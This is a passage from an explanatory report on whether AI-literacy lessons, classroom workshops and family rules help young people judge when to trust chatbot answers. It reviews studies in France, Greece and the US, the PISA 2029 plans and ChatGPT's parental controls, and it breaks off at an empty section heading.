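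Neither synthesis reports reliance as an outcome, so few if any of the studies appear to have measured which AI answers students accepted. An effect of 0.89 on AI literacy could therefore occur without any change in students' ability to tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones.

The abstracts don't give the share of studies with control groups either. Without a control group, improvement could come from taking the same test twice or from what children learn about AI outside school. The October analysis also found no significant differences by school level, publication year or publication type, and treats this as a sign of consistently positive effects. With only 16 articles, it could easily have missed large differences.

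*When AI Is—and Is Not—Needed* (Erbaş and Topçubaşı, 2026) reports a Turkish experiment with 93 third graders in four classes. One group spent eight weeks on Lego design problems, while a control group of similar size had its usual lessons. The study examined whether the children could distinguish machine learning from fixed rules and reason about training data, model error and when to use AI. A child could do all of this well and still believe whatever a chatbot told her, so even with a control group, the study leaves the question of trust open.

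The term "AI literacy" also covers very different activities. Gu and Ericson (2025), in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*, reviewed 124 studies and found it applied both to training undergraduates to use ChatGPT and to letting kindergarten children play with social robots. An average across such different activities doesn't describe any of them very well. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy*, an August 2026 review summarised by the Stanford research initiative SCALE, found that 97% of studies addressed knowledge and 96% skills, but only 60% addressed agency. Skills can include writing a good prompt, so students in the 96% may not have practised judging answers.

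The measures are often questionnaires. Peh and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Lintner that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of them based on performance. The rest rely on people's ratings of their own skill. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes one such scale, AILS, whose 12 items cover awareness, use, evaluation and ethics. A student who agrees that she can evaluate AI's answers may be right, overconfident or too modest. She might even rate herself lower after a good lesson, because she has learned how many mistakes she used to miss.

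Knowledge tests are an improvement because they have right answers, but most ask about AI in general. *A systematic literature review of generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) literacy in schools* found that students were moderately well informed but struggled with critical evaluation. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), which evaluates the French classroom workshop, recommends measuring what students do as well as what they report.

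Problems in related research are another reason to be careful with the large averages. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 14 meta-analyses of AI tools for learning, in which Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, found impossible statistics, references to papers that don't exist and comparisons that couldn't show what they were meant to. In one study, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions at all. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* re-examined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found severe publication bias. These problems in research on learning *with* AI don't prove anything about lessons *about* AI, but the two fields are closely related, and an effect of 0.89 is suspiciously large for a school subject.

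### What PISA 2029 could reveal

Much better data may come from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which will include media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run that round, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy* describes simulated online environments that include social media and generative AI tools, so students will have to carry out tasks as well as answer questions about them.

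*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first draft of the assessment framework. One of its five competences, "analyse and evaluate", is the ability to assess the purpose, bias, relevance and credibility of content from people and from AI. The expert group recommends giving it a quarter of the testing time. In an example task, a student receives instructions in a chat tool, reads a news page, types her own keywords into a new browser tab and compares several sites before submitting a response.

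A test like that could show whether students check, what they check and whether checking helps them, none of which a questionnaire can show. If the simulated AI tool gave both right and wrong answers, the OECD could also calculate discrimination and response bias for every country.

However, the draft leans towards scepticism. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues want students to approach media messages sceptically and verify their claims, and none of their three performance levels mentions recognising that an AI's answer is right. Suppose students in one country accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, while those in another accept 70% and 30%. A test that counted only accepted errors would rank the second country well ahead, yet students in the first are slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a d' of 1.28 against 1.05. The draft will change after a pilot study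 and a field trial, so there is still time to include and score correct answers.

To compare students fairly in PISA, the OECD will need a simulated assistant with a fixed set of mistakes, and by 2029 these may not resemble the mistakes of the assistants students use at home. PISA could show that students in one country judge answers better than students in another. But countries that teach AI literacy also differ from others in wealth, schooling and much else, so it would take randomised trials to find out whether the lessons were the reason.

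### Learning from AI and judging its answers

Research on whether AI helps students learn doesn't show whether they use it wisely, though news coverage often treats it as if it did. The most thorough recent review is Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published on 10 November. It found that 52 of the 1,686 papers in its collection, about 3%, could test cause and effect, up from 20 papers in the March edition. Five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, compared with none in the March edition. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) covered the review for the newspaper Education Week.

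Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In the March edition, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) had found that AI improved students' maths practice, programming projects and writing while they could use it, but results were mixed once they had to work alone.

None of this measures calibration. A girl might use a chatbot for 20 quadratic equations, accept the 19 correct solutions and catch the one mistake. Her trust is well calibrated, but she may still fail an exam without the chatbot because she never practised solving the equations. A boy whose school gives him a carefully designed AI maths tutor might learn a lot and get better marks without ever seeing a wrong answer, so nobody would know how he'd treat a less reliable assistant.

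The two outcomes affect each other. If spotting a wrong formula takes knowledge of chemistry, a student who lets AI do her chemistry homework may gradually lose the ability to judge its answers. Ordinary subject teaching might therefore improve calibration as much as a unit on AI would. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by giving the same mix of right and wrong AI answers to students who have similar knowledge of AI but different knowledge of the subject.

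### Teachers' own judgement

All these lessons depend on teachers, but little is known about how well teachers judge AI. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) reports a mismatch between teachers' ratings of their own AI literacy and their results on objective measures. Most objective tests were designed for students, so schools usually have to rely on teachers' self-ratings to judge whether staff are ready. In *Generative artificial intelligence in K-12 education*, Zhang, Lai and Yu (2026) found shortcomings in educators' AI literacy and called for targeted training. Evidence on training is also limited. *Kartografie des Forschungsfeldes* (2026), a German review of 142 articles on AI literacy, lists studies of professional development among the gaps in the research.

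A teacher's mistakes about AI would matter more than a student's because the whole class hears them. A teacher who formed her view of AI in 2024, when ChatGPT failed maths puzzles meant for 14-year-olds, may still be telling students not to trust it with maths.

Good judgement may not be enough either. Suppose an assistant answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. Even a teacher who recognises 95% of its wrong answers and 95% of its right ones will flag about five wrong answers and about five right ones. About half of the "errors" she shows the class will then be correct answers. She can avoid this by looking up each example before the lesson, and training could usefully start with that habit.

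Teachers also need to know less when students can check the facts themselves. For example, a class can phone or walk past a recommended restaurant to find out whether it still exists.

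## Classroom workshops that let students practise judging AI answers

Some researchers have given students practice at judging chatbot answers and then observed what they did. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, by Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, describes the most careful of these studies, which took place in a French middle school. Students who had attended a two-hour workshop behaved differently two days later, and mostly for the better, unlike the students who read the four-minute lesson in Estonia. The evidence that the French students' judgement improved is weaker.

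### The French workshop

The workshop began with an explanation of how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. The class discussed common problems in AI answers, and then students worked in small groups on tasks unrelated to the later test. Each group received a goal and a ready-made prompt (the request a user types). They predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and, if necessary, revised the prompt or asked for more.

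In the test, 76 students who had attended a workshop and 40 who hadn't, all aged about 13 to 15, solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The problems were on paper so that students couldn't paste them into the chatbot. Each came with a suggested prompt, which the student could use or replace. Three of the prompts were well specified, and three left out information the chatbot needed. As an invented example, a problem might ask why an ice cube melts faster on a metal plate than on a wooden one, with the poor prompt "Why do some ice cubes melt faster?" Nobody told the students that some prompts were poor. After reading the chatbot's reply, the students rated it, asked more questions if they wished, and wrote an answer in their own words.

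| | With the workshop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Underspecified prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Gap between the two rates | 22.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Average discrimination (d') | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Asked more after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group accepted 15 percentage points fewer of the poor prompts than the other group did, but only 5 points fewer of the good ones, so the gap between its acceptance rates for good and poor prompts was 10.4 points wider. This is consistent with the workshop group being better at telling good prompts from poor ones.

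But chance could also explain it. Clerc and colleagues tested whether the workshop's effect differed between good and poor prompts and found no significant difference (p = .228). The difference in d' wasn't significant either (p = .150). By a rough calculation, the workshop could have done anything from narrowing the gap by 4 points to widening it by 24. Only the drop for poor prompts was significant, but that doesn't establish that the two drops differ.

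Students accepted 74% of the good prompts and 52% of the poor ones. General scepticism would have produced quite similar figures, about 70% and 56%, even if the students had become no better at telling good prompts from poor ones.

The workshop group leaned less towards accepting prompts, since the group percentages give a response bias, c, of −0.62 without the workshop and −0.35 with it. Clerc and colleagues report no difference in response bias, which seems to count against general scepticism, but they measured it with β, which equals $e^{c \times d'}$ and therefore stays close to 1 whenever discrimination is weak. The same percentages give a β of 0.79 without the workshop and 0.81 with it.

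### What students did after they had doubts

The clearest result was that students who had accepted a poor prompt asked the chatbot follow-up questions in 59% of cases after the workshop, compared with 28% without it, a statistically significant difference. In the workshop group, these questions were associated with final answers that scored about 5 points higher on a 20-point scale, but the other group showed no such improvement.

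Asking more questions made sense here because the first reply usually lacked something, but it's a poor way to check a fact. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), a study of students' accounts of AI errors, notes that when a chatbot changes its answer after an objection, the student can't tell whether it has corrected itself or is just agreeing. The main French comparison covered only poor prompts, so the workshop may have taught students to ask more questions whether or not they needed to.

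The workshop may also have reduced the harm from unnecessary doubt. Untrained students scored 4.3 points lower on average when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept it, while workshop students scored 1.6 points higher. Many untrained students apparently wrote a worse prompt than the one they had rejected, much as the Estonian students rejected a wrong answer and then picked another wrong one.

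The workshop group's final scores were about a point higher. A randomly chosen workshop student would score better than a randomly chosen student from the other group about 62% of the time. GPT-4o did the marking. On a sample checked beforehand, its marks matched those of human markers about as closely as the human markers' marks matched each other. All the students had a chatbot during the test, so the scores don't show whether anyone learned more science.

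### Judging a prompt and judging an answer

A student might be very good at spotting a vague prompt and still believe whatever answer comes back. The d' in this study measures how well students told good prompts from poor ones, so it isn't directly comparable with a d' for telling right answers from wrong ones. Clerc and colleagues explicitly treat the prompt decision as a test of whether students notice missing information, and their workshop did not include checking facts against outside sources.

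The students' ratings of the chatbot's replies are a closer measure of calibration. Prompt quality affected these ratings significantly more in the workshop group than in the other group (p = .012). It's unclear what this means, because the text describes the outcome as the accuracy of students' judgements, while the graph's caption describes it as the probability of judging a reply correct. If the caption is right, workshop students were better at telling good replies from bad ones. If the text is right, they might have improved on the good replies or done worse on the bad ones. The analysis also includes only the prompts that students chose to accept, and the two groups had made different choices.

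A student today would probably photograph the whole problem, which would supply the missing details. Some assistants would also ask for anything missing. The student would still have to decide whether the reply is right.

### Who took part

Which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start in science ability or teaching quality. The groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, which is only slightly reassuring.

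Of the 162 students who began the study, Clerc and colleagues excluded 27 workshop students who were away on the day of the test and another 19 who didn't finish all six problems. The results therefore leave out at least a quarter of the workshop group. The researchers blame the end-of-year timetable for the absences, but if less keen students were also more likely to be away, those who remained would have done better even without a workshop.

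The statistical tests also don't account for classmates sharing teachers and influencing each other. At ordinary class sizes, 162 students would fill about six classes. If differences between classes accounted for a tenth of the variation in scores, 116 students in six classes would provide only about as much information as 41 students each from a different class. The difference in scores was barely significant (p = .040) even without correcting for this.

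### What students say about themselves

Before the test, students answered one questionnaire about AI, including how reliable they thought ChatGPT was and whether they knew its limits, and another about how well they monitored their own thinking. Neither set of answers predicted which prompts students accepted, how they rated the replies or whether they asked more questions. The correlations with final scores were also close to zero, at 0.01 for the AI questionnaire and 0.04 for the other.

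The workshop barely changed the answers to the AI questionnaire either. Scores did not change significantly on any of its six parts, one of which measured trust, after correction for multiple tests. A school that relied only on the questionnaire would have missed the jump in follow-up questions and concluded that the workshop did almost nothing.

These null results are inconclusive. With 116 students, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of nearly 0.2, and nobody had validated the AI questionnaire for this age group. Clerc and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Abdelghani and others that used the same kind of science task and did find links. Students with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling good prompts from poor ones, while those who said they monitored their own thinking behaved more carefully.

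Still, other studies give reasons to distrust young people's ratings of their own skill. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a study of Chinese middle-school students, found that they generally overestimated their AI literacy. In *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025), Xiao, Hou and colleagues tested an online module on writing prompts with 111 secondary students in East Asia. The students wrote prompts for three situations, such as preparing for a quiz, and got immediate feedback from an AI marker. After the module, their confidence that they knew how to learn with AI had risen by about 10%, but their average score on a six-question test stayed at 4.4.

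The prompts hardly improved. The share that gave the chatbot any background rose from 4% on the first task to 11% on the third, and the other qualities compared across all three tasks didn't change significantly. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the test was too easy to show much improvement, and they didn't measure whether students got better at judging the chatbot's answers. Greater confidence could be a drawback if it makes students less inclined to check its answers.

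### Disillusionment after seeing errors

Students soon talk about an AI differently once they are shown its mistakes. Solyst, Yang and colleagues ran workshops for 26 American middle-school girls, described in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024). One group's workshop lasted 45 minutes and the other's lasted 90. The programme organisers didn't want ChatGPT used live, so the girls looked at screenshots of five answers and marked each as right, wrong or unsure.

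Three of the answers were wrong: a long multiplication, a list of research papers, and instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. The girls judged these wrong answers to be right 59% of the time. The Google Docs instructions fooled the most girls (73%), apparently because the numbered steps looked authoritative. Some girls trusted the multiplication because ChatGPT had shown its working.

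In one group, a few girls noticed something odd in that working and did the sum themselves, and others then did the same. In that group, 36% accepted the wrong result, compared with 67% in the other group, where very few tried the sum. The groups had only 14 and 12 girls, so the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that checking can spread through a classroom without a lecture on critical thinking.

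After learning which answers were wrong, the girls found it easier to think of drawbacks. One asked why anyone should trust ChatGPT with medical questions if it couldn't multiply. Solyst and colleagues call this shift disillusionment, meaning a more realistic view of what the system can do. They suggest using the game to teach AI literacy.

The new view may not have been more realistic. Multiplying two five-digit numbers was an odd weakness of language models at the time, and it revealed little about their knowledge of medicine. The girls had expected ChatGPT to be good at arithmetic because calculators are, and one of them drew a broad conclusion when it failed. Solyst and colleagues didn't give the girls a second set of answers to judge, so nobody knows whether they became better at spotting errors or would have doubted right answers too. The researchers also don't report how many girls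 accepted the two right answers in the first set.

A similar change happened in Greece. Sivenas and Maragkaki (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Secondary Education*, introduced 45 students aged 16 and 17 to ChatGPT in May 2024. In one activity, students had it write a five-question quiz on a subject they found difficult and then answer its own questions, to show them that it could be wrong. According to Sivenas and Maragkaki, 42 of the 45 had believed beforehand that it never made mistakes. (The students filled in their only questionnaire at the end, so it's unclear how the researchers established this.)

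Afterwards, 33 students said they would use ChatGPT for topics they already knew something about, because they now realised it could make mistakes. Thirteen would still use it to learn new things without considering errors. Using ChatGPT only for familiar topics is more discriminating than distrusting it in general, because students can spot more mistakes there. But they would lose its help where they need it most, even in subjects where it is nearly always right. Some students planned to check answers online instead and complained about the extra time. The study didn't track whether the students acted on these intentions.

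### Puzzles that AI gets wrong

For younger children, the mistakes need to be easier to see. In *AI just keeps guessing*, Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a game called AI Puzzlers from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that researchers use to test AI. The player looks at pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Twenty-one children aged 6 to 11 played the game in two 90-minute sessions. They solved each puzzle themselves, asked GPT-4o to try, compared the results and asked it to explain its solution.

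The children expected the AI to succeed and laughed when it failed. Even those who couldn't yet read fluently saw the mistakes at once. One boy pressed the button repeatedly, noticed that the answer changed every time, and concluded that the AI was only guessing. His test also works on a chatbot, because a model that is uncertain often gives different answers to the same question, though it can also repeat the same mistake. In another group, the AI improved on its second try and the children predicted further improvement on the third. When it did worse, they decided that its mind was different from theirs.

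Some children also compared the AI's explanations with its grids. According to one explanation, the AI had kept the corners white while making a complete teal frame. A boy thought the explanation was right and the drawing wrong, but an 11-year-old girl pointed out that the explanation contradicted itself. Checking whether an explanation makes sense might help with written answers too, although a history answer can be consistent and still get the date wrong.

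The game gives children excellent feedback on mistakes but very little practice at accepting right answers. Dangol and colleagues chose these puzzles because they were easy for children and hard for AI, so a child who rejected every AI solution would nearly always have been right. One boy called the AI "stupid" and thought it only got lucky. Leading models have since become much better at ARC puzzles, so a child who still holds that view will be wrong about them.

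### Building and programming an assistant

Workshops can raise trust as well as lower it. In *Learning Affects Trust*, Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues (2022) taught parents and children (average age 14) from several countries to program Alexa. Over two online sessions of about three and a half hours each, the families discussed the effects of technology on society and built a program that calculated a carbon footprint. Forty-nine people completed at least one survey.

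About a quarter of the written answers reported a change in trust after the programming, most often because the person had learned where Alexa gets its information. The change went in different directions. Participants from the United States, Singapore, Canada and New Zealand rated Alexa as less competent afterwards, while people who had never studied AI before rated it as more dependable. This second group also reportedly had more trust that its information was correct. (In the published averages, a lower score means more trust in that comparison but less trust in another, so its direction is a little uncertain.)

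Parents and children also gave different reasons. Just over half of the parents' reasons concerned Alexa's competence, compared with 13% of the children's. Almost half of the children's reasons concerned its integrity, which roughly means honesty. The numbers are small, but a parent and child who agree that they trust an assistant less may mean different things.

Van Brummelen and colleagues recommend activities that raise or lower trust, depending on what is appropriate, but leave the definition of appropriate trust to future research. Without that definition, they couldn't determine whether the newcomers' extra trust was an improvement. It may have been, if the newcomers had underestimated Alexa. But they may simply have come to like Alexa because they had made it work, much as the girls in the screenshot workshop lost faith in something after watching it fail.

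Ozturk and colleagues ran workshops in which young people built their own chatbots, and hid mistakes in the chatbots' replies. An AI model rated each student's instructions to the chatbot, and if it found them vague or inconsistent, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be plausible but wrong. The mistakes stopped once the instructions were good enough. Students could ask a second model to check a reply or compare two models' answers.

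Afterwards, the middle and high school students rated their understanding of AI and their awareness of its errors significantly higher. The study had no comparison group, and the surveys didn't test whether students caught more errors. The design might also teach students that clear instructions prevent all mistakes, when a real assistant can give a wrong answer to a clear question.

### What might make the difference

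| Study | Learners | Length | What they practised | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerc and colleagues | 116 aged 13–15 | 2 hours | Predicting, testing and judging replies | Fewer poor prompts accepted, more follow-up questions |
| Solyst and colleagues | 26 middle-school girls | 45 or 90 minutes | Judging five screenshots | More doubts in discussion |
| Sivenas and Maragkaki | 45 aged 16–17 | Under 2 hours | Using ChatGPT and seeing it make errors | Many would limit it to familiar topics |
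| Dangol and colleagues | 21 aged 6–11 | 3 hours | Comparing AI's solutions with their own | Less faith in AI's ability |
| Van Brummelen and colleagues | 49 children and parents | 7 hours | Programming Alexa | Trust rose for some and fell for others |
| Ozturk and colleagues | 115 aged 8–18 | 6 to 13 hours | Building and testing chatbots | Higher self-ratings |

Of the studies in the table, only the French one measured what students did with both good and poor material, so we can't conclude that the other workshops changed only attitudes. They might have improved people's ability to tell good material from poor as much as the French workshop did, or made it worse, without the researchers noticing. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, for example, the adults who played the game reported AI literacy about 0.6 standard deviations higher than the video group, even though trust fell about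 equally in both.

The Estonian trial did measure both kinds of decision. Its gap was narrower with the lesson by about as much as the French gap was wider with the workshop, but the samples are so small that even this contrast could be due to chance. The studies also differ in the students' ages, what they judged and how soon they were tested. So the usual explanation, that practice works and reading doesn't, is plausible but unproven.

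There is little evidence so far on whether longer programmes work better. The longest ones in the table lasted several times as long as the French workshop, but nobody tested their students' judgement in a way that allows a comparison. Ignat (2026), in *Fostering Critical Thinking toward AI Generated Content in Middle School Students*, evaluated a course of five sessions, again without assigning students at random. A longer course has room for more examples and for a second round of practice after students have had time to forget the first, which is probably more useful than extra hours of explanation.

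The mix of examples may matter more than the length of the workshop. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of how to teach programming with AI, recommends repeated practice with output that is correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, plausible but unsuited to the situation, or correct for the wrong reason. It also recommends giving students independent ways to check the output, such as running a test or reading the documentation. Checking is easier in programming than in many other subjects because a crash is clear evidence of an error.

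A chemistry teacher could do something similar with 20 AI answers on last month's topic, ten right, five obviously wrong and five subtly wrong. Students would mark each one as accept, reject or look up, then check it against the textbook, and the teacher would count rejected right answers as well as accepted wrong ones. The subtle mistakes matter because, according to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, students catch obvious errors in familiar subjects but miss faulty reasoning in unfamiliar ones.

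Students' knowledge of the subject limits what these workshops can achieve. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* cites a study of beginner programmers in which stronger students ignored an AI's poor suggestions, while struggling students followed them and got further off track. A workshop might even widen that gap if only students who already know something about the subject can use what it teaches.

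Students also start from different levels of trust. Haritz and colleagues summarise research suggesting that beginners tend to reject AI, people with moderate AI literacy trust it most appropriately, and very heavy users may rely on it too much. Yet the Greek students and the American girls were mostly beginners, and they trusted ChatGPT too much. A teacher could start by having the class judge a few right and wrong AI answers to see whether students trust the AI too much or too little, then decide whether to show them more of its errors or more of its successes.

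The French slides and script are free online, so other schools could repeat the workshop with a fairer comparison. They could draw lots to decide which classes attend before the test and which attend afterwards, so that nobody misses out. One school with six classes wouldn't be enough, because there are only 20 ways to split six classes into two groups of three. Even if the workshop had no effect, all three workshop classes would beat the other three by luck one time in 20.

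## How families supervise chatbots and what restrictions do in practice

Few young people will attend a workshop like the French one. Most learn at home or on their own phones when to believe a chatbot, under whatever rules their parents have made. Interviews and forum posts show how parents decide on those rules and how children respond, which questionnaires mostly miss. But the families in these studies are few and unusual, so the findings are better evidence of what can happen than of how common it is.

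### Twelve families with a shared account

*Exploring Families' Use and Mediation of Generative AI* (Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 12 American families in which a parent and child shared a ChatGPT account. Ten of the 14 children were aged 8 to 12, too young to have their own account under ChatGPT's rules. The researchers sorted what parents did into four strategies. Berkane and colleagues later looked for the same four strategies in 139 Reddit posts from parenting communities.

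| Strategy | What it meant in practice | Zhang and colleagues' families (of 12) | Berkane and colleagues' parenting posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-use | Using the chatbot together | 9 | 3% |
| Restriction | Making the child ask first, blocking or deleting apps | 6 | 39% |
| Supervision | Reading chats, screening questions, allowing only shared devices | 5 | 37% |
| Talk (active mediation) | Discussing rules, risks or how it works | 3 | 32% |

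Co-use was common in one study and almost absent in the other, probably because the two studies sampled families differently. Zhang and colleagues recruited people who shared an account, while the Reddit posts were about AI companions and came mostly from worried parents. We can't tell from either figure how many families use chatbots together. Even among the families who shared an account, only three had made talking about AI part of how they managed it.

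Zhang and colleagues also describe six family profiles: skeptical, cautious, hands-on, together, trusting and independent. The profiles depend on how much the parents control the child's use, how often the family uses ChatGPT together, and how much they trust it. The study's measure of trust combines ChatGPT's safeguards with the quality of its information. This makes calibration hard to judge, because a mother could be right that ChatGPT rarely produces sexual content but mistaken about how often it gets dates wrong.

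Several parents seem to have treated a chatbot's safety as a reason to trust its accuracy, or at least not to have separated the two. Eight families trusted generative AI more than other technologies, and some explained that a chatbot, unlike social media, doesn't put a child in touch with strangers. That is a good reason to worry less about strangers, but it doesn't make the chatbot's answers more reliable. Five families raised inaccurate information as a concern, and six raised a robot uprising.

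These findings come from 12 families, most of them well educated and comfortable with technology. Parents and children were interviewed together, so a child who used ChatGPT in ways her parents disliked had good reason not to mention it.

### When a parent trusts the assistant too much

Using a chatbot together can give a child feedback on her judgement, but only if someone checks the answers. Some families in the study used ChatGPT to settle disagreements instead. In one, the parents disagreed with their son and his brothers about the name of a shell, apparently from a video game, and asked ChatGPT whether it was "a blue shell". If they meant the one in Mario Kart, players call it the blue shell, but its official name is the Spiny Shell. A "yes" would have been reasonable, but it would not have told the family which name was official.

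The name of a shell is unimportant, but a child who watches her parents end an argument about it by reading out a chatbot's answer learns that the chatbot's word is final. If a father reads out 20 answers in a month without checking them and one is wrong, all 20 will look correct to his daughter.

The same family trusted ChatGPT more than Google. During the interview, the boy typed his parent's phone number into both. Google returned personal details, while ChatGPT returned nothing. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that using AI together shapes how families see it, though here it may only have confirmed what the family already thought. The comparison was a quite sensible but very small test of privacy, and a child might remember it as proof that ChatGPT is more trustworthy than Google in general.

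Another parent, who knew little about generative AI, asked ChatGPT for a good bakery and thought it odd when it suggested asking a local friend. That was arguably a good answer, since a friend would know whether the bakery was still open. A parent who treats an admission of limits as a fault could teach a child to prefer an assistant that guesses. This parent and her daughter also used ChatGPT to go over maths homework, and when they disagreed about the method, they asked it to explain the steps. This was better than asking it who was right, because they could follow the steps and judge for themselves.

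Some parents trust a chatbot because they misunderstand how it works. *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI*, by Yu, Sharma and colleagues, reports interviews with 13 parents and seven teenagers in early 2024. Most of the parents thought generative AI worked like a search engine, and some believed that it checked its facts before answering. Many assistants now search the web, so the first belief is less wrong than it was, but an assistant can find a web page without checking whether it's true. Parents who think the assistant has already checked its facts have no reason to check them themselves.

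Neither study tested the children's own judgement, so the idea that parents pass on their overtrust is an inference from what these families said and did. There is also little direct evidence for a similar, older worry that children assume a parent approves of a television programme if the parent says nothing while they watch it together.

Co-use can be very different when the parent knows more about AI. One parent in Zhang and colleagues' study had worked on a project that helped train Bard, an earlier version of Google's Gemini. This parent had no rules about AI, but paused during the interview to teach the child how to cross-check information, comparing the strengths and weaknesses of Google, Alexa and other sources. The child already knew that ChatGPT's information could be years out of date. Comparing sources by what each does well is close to what calibrated trust requires, though we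 don't know how the child behaves alone with a chatbot.

### Different worries

The parents Yu and colleagues interviewed worried mostly about sexual or violent content, the data that companies collect, and children taking a chatbot's answers as the truth. Nearly all also feared that their children would stop thinking for themselves in schoolwork. The teenagers, and others whose Reddit posts the researchers read, worried more about becoming dependent on a virtual relationship. They also feared that classmates would use AI to harass people in group chats, or build a chatbot from someone's personal details.

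Parents worried about accuracy more than teenagers did, but they don't seem to have given much advice about it. Most of the teenagers said their parents had not told them how to use tools like ChatGPT or warned them of the dangers. Their parents were more likely to share interesting or positive news stories about AI. Many parents felt they didn't understand the subject well enough, and some thought schools should teach it. The study included only seven teenagers, most of whom didn't have a parent taking part, so it can't show how many families talk about AI.

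Some of the teenagers' own posts show striking trust in AI. Berkane and colleagues paraphrase one teenager who believed an AI's prediction that they would not reach a goal, on the grounds that an AI knew better. No parent could have checked whether that prediction was right, and a warning about made-up sources wouldn't have helped. The researchers considered counting overtrust as a separate risk but dropped it as too general, so their figures don't show how common such posts are.

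They also point out that a teenager probably won't confide in a chatbot while her mother is watching. Co-use therefore won't reveal that kind of use, and parents can learn about it only if she tells them.

### What parents want to see

*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, by Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, describes interviews with 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18. Each parent read up to 12 short simulated exchanges between a child and a chatbot, and said what worried them, how the chatbot should have replied and what they would want to know about it.

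Twenty of the 24 parents wanted an alert when something concerning came up, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries (they could ask for more than one). Parents of younger children were more likely to want everything, while parents of teenagers tended to prefer alerts. Parents rarely wanted the chatbot simply to refuse. Nineteen wanted it to correct the child's thinking, for instance by explaining that a locked door is usually locked for a reason, and 16 wanted it to send the child to a parent or another source of help in some cases.

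These wishes are reasonable, but they are about danger and behaviour. The exchanges covered things like starting a fire, hacking an account and writing a cruel joke about a classmate. Perhaps only one, about forgetting to turn off the stove, was mainly a request for facts. Driscoll and colleagues list the parents' concerns, and none is that an answer was false. That may be because the exchanges contained few errors, so the study can't show whether parents would notice them. Still, a tool built to meet these wishes would alert a father if his son asked about fire, but not if the chatbot gave his son a wrong answer about photosynthesis.

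Alerts also involve the same trade-off as trust, between missing real problems and raising false alarms. One parent in Yu and colleagues' study had bought her daughter a phone that scans messages for signs of danger. It flagged the girl for typing that she had taken an Advil for a headache. A parent who gets many alerts like that may stop reading them.

### What ChatGPT's parental controls do

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and has changed them several times since. A parent and a teenager have to link their accounts before the controls work. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed these settings in late October 2026:

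| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On | Extra safeguards against graphic content, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals |
| Quiet hours | Off | Blocks ChatGPT at set times |
| Study mode and study hours | Off | New chats start with tutoring, either always or at set times |
| Health | On where available | Lets the teenager connect health data |
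| Voice and image generation | On | Lets the teenager use these features |
| Saved memories | On in most places | Lets ChatGPT personalise its answers |
| Use of chats to improve models | On | Lets OpenAI use the conversations |
| Online access for coding and browsing tools | On | Lets these tools connect to websites and other services |
| Safety notifications | On | Alerts the parent to a few serious concerns |

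Parents can't read the conversations. They may get a notification if trained reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm or signs of disordered eating, or if OpenAI closes the account over conversations about violence. The notification briefly describes the type of concern, without a transcript. The 13 parents in Driscoll and colleagues' study who wanted transcripts would not get them from OpenAI, and the 20 who wanted alerts would get them for fewer things than they wanted. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

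Some of the settings do less than their names suggest. Turning off Health disconnects any health data but doesn't stop a teenager from asking about symptoms or medicines. A parent who thinks it blocks those questions may skip a conversation about which medical answers to check. None of the settings deals with accuracy. Study mode comes closest, because it gives hints and questions instead of finished answers, so the student has to form her own view. That doesn't necessarily make her better at judging a finished answer when she does get one.

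Advice about these controls goes out of date as quickly as advice about chatbots. In early August, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed the setting that lets the company use a teenager's chats to improve its models as off by default. By late October, it was on by default. The August page also didn't list study hours, a Health setting or alerts about eating disorders.

Teenagers whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's may still get some protection. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), since August 2026 the company has automatically placed users in a teen version of ChatGPT if they say they are 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18.

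### How well the controls worked in tests

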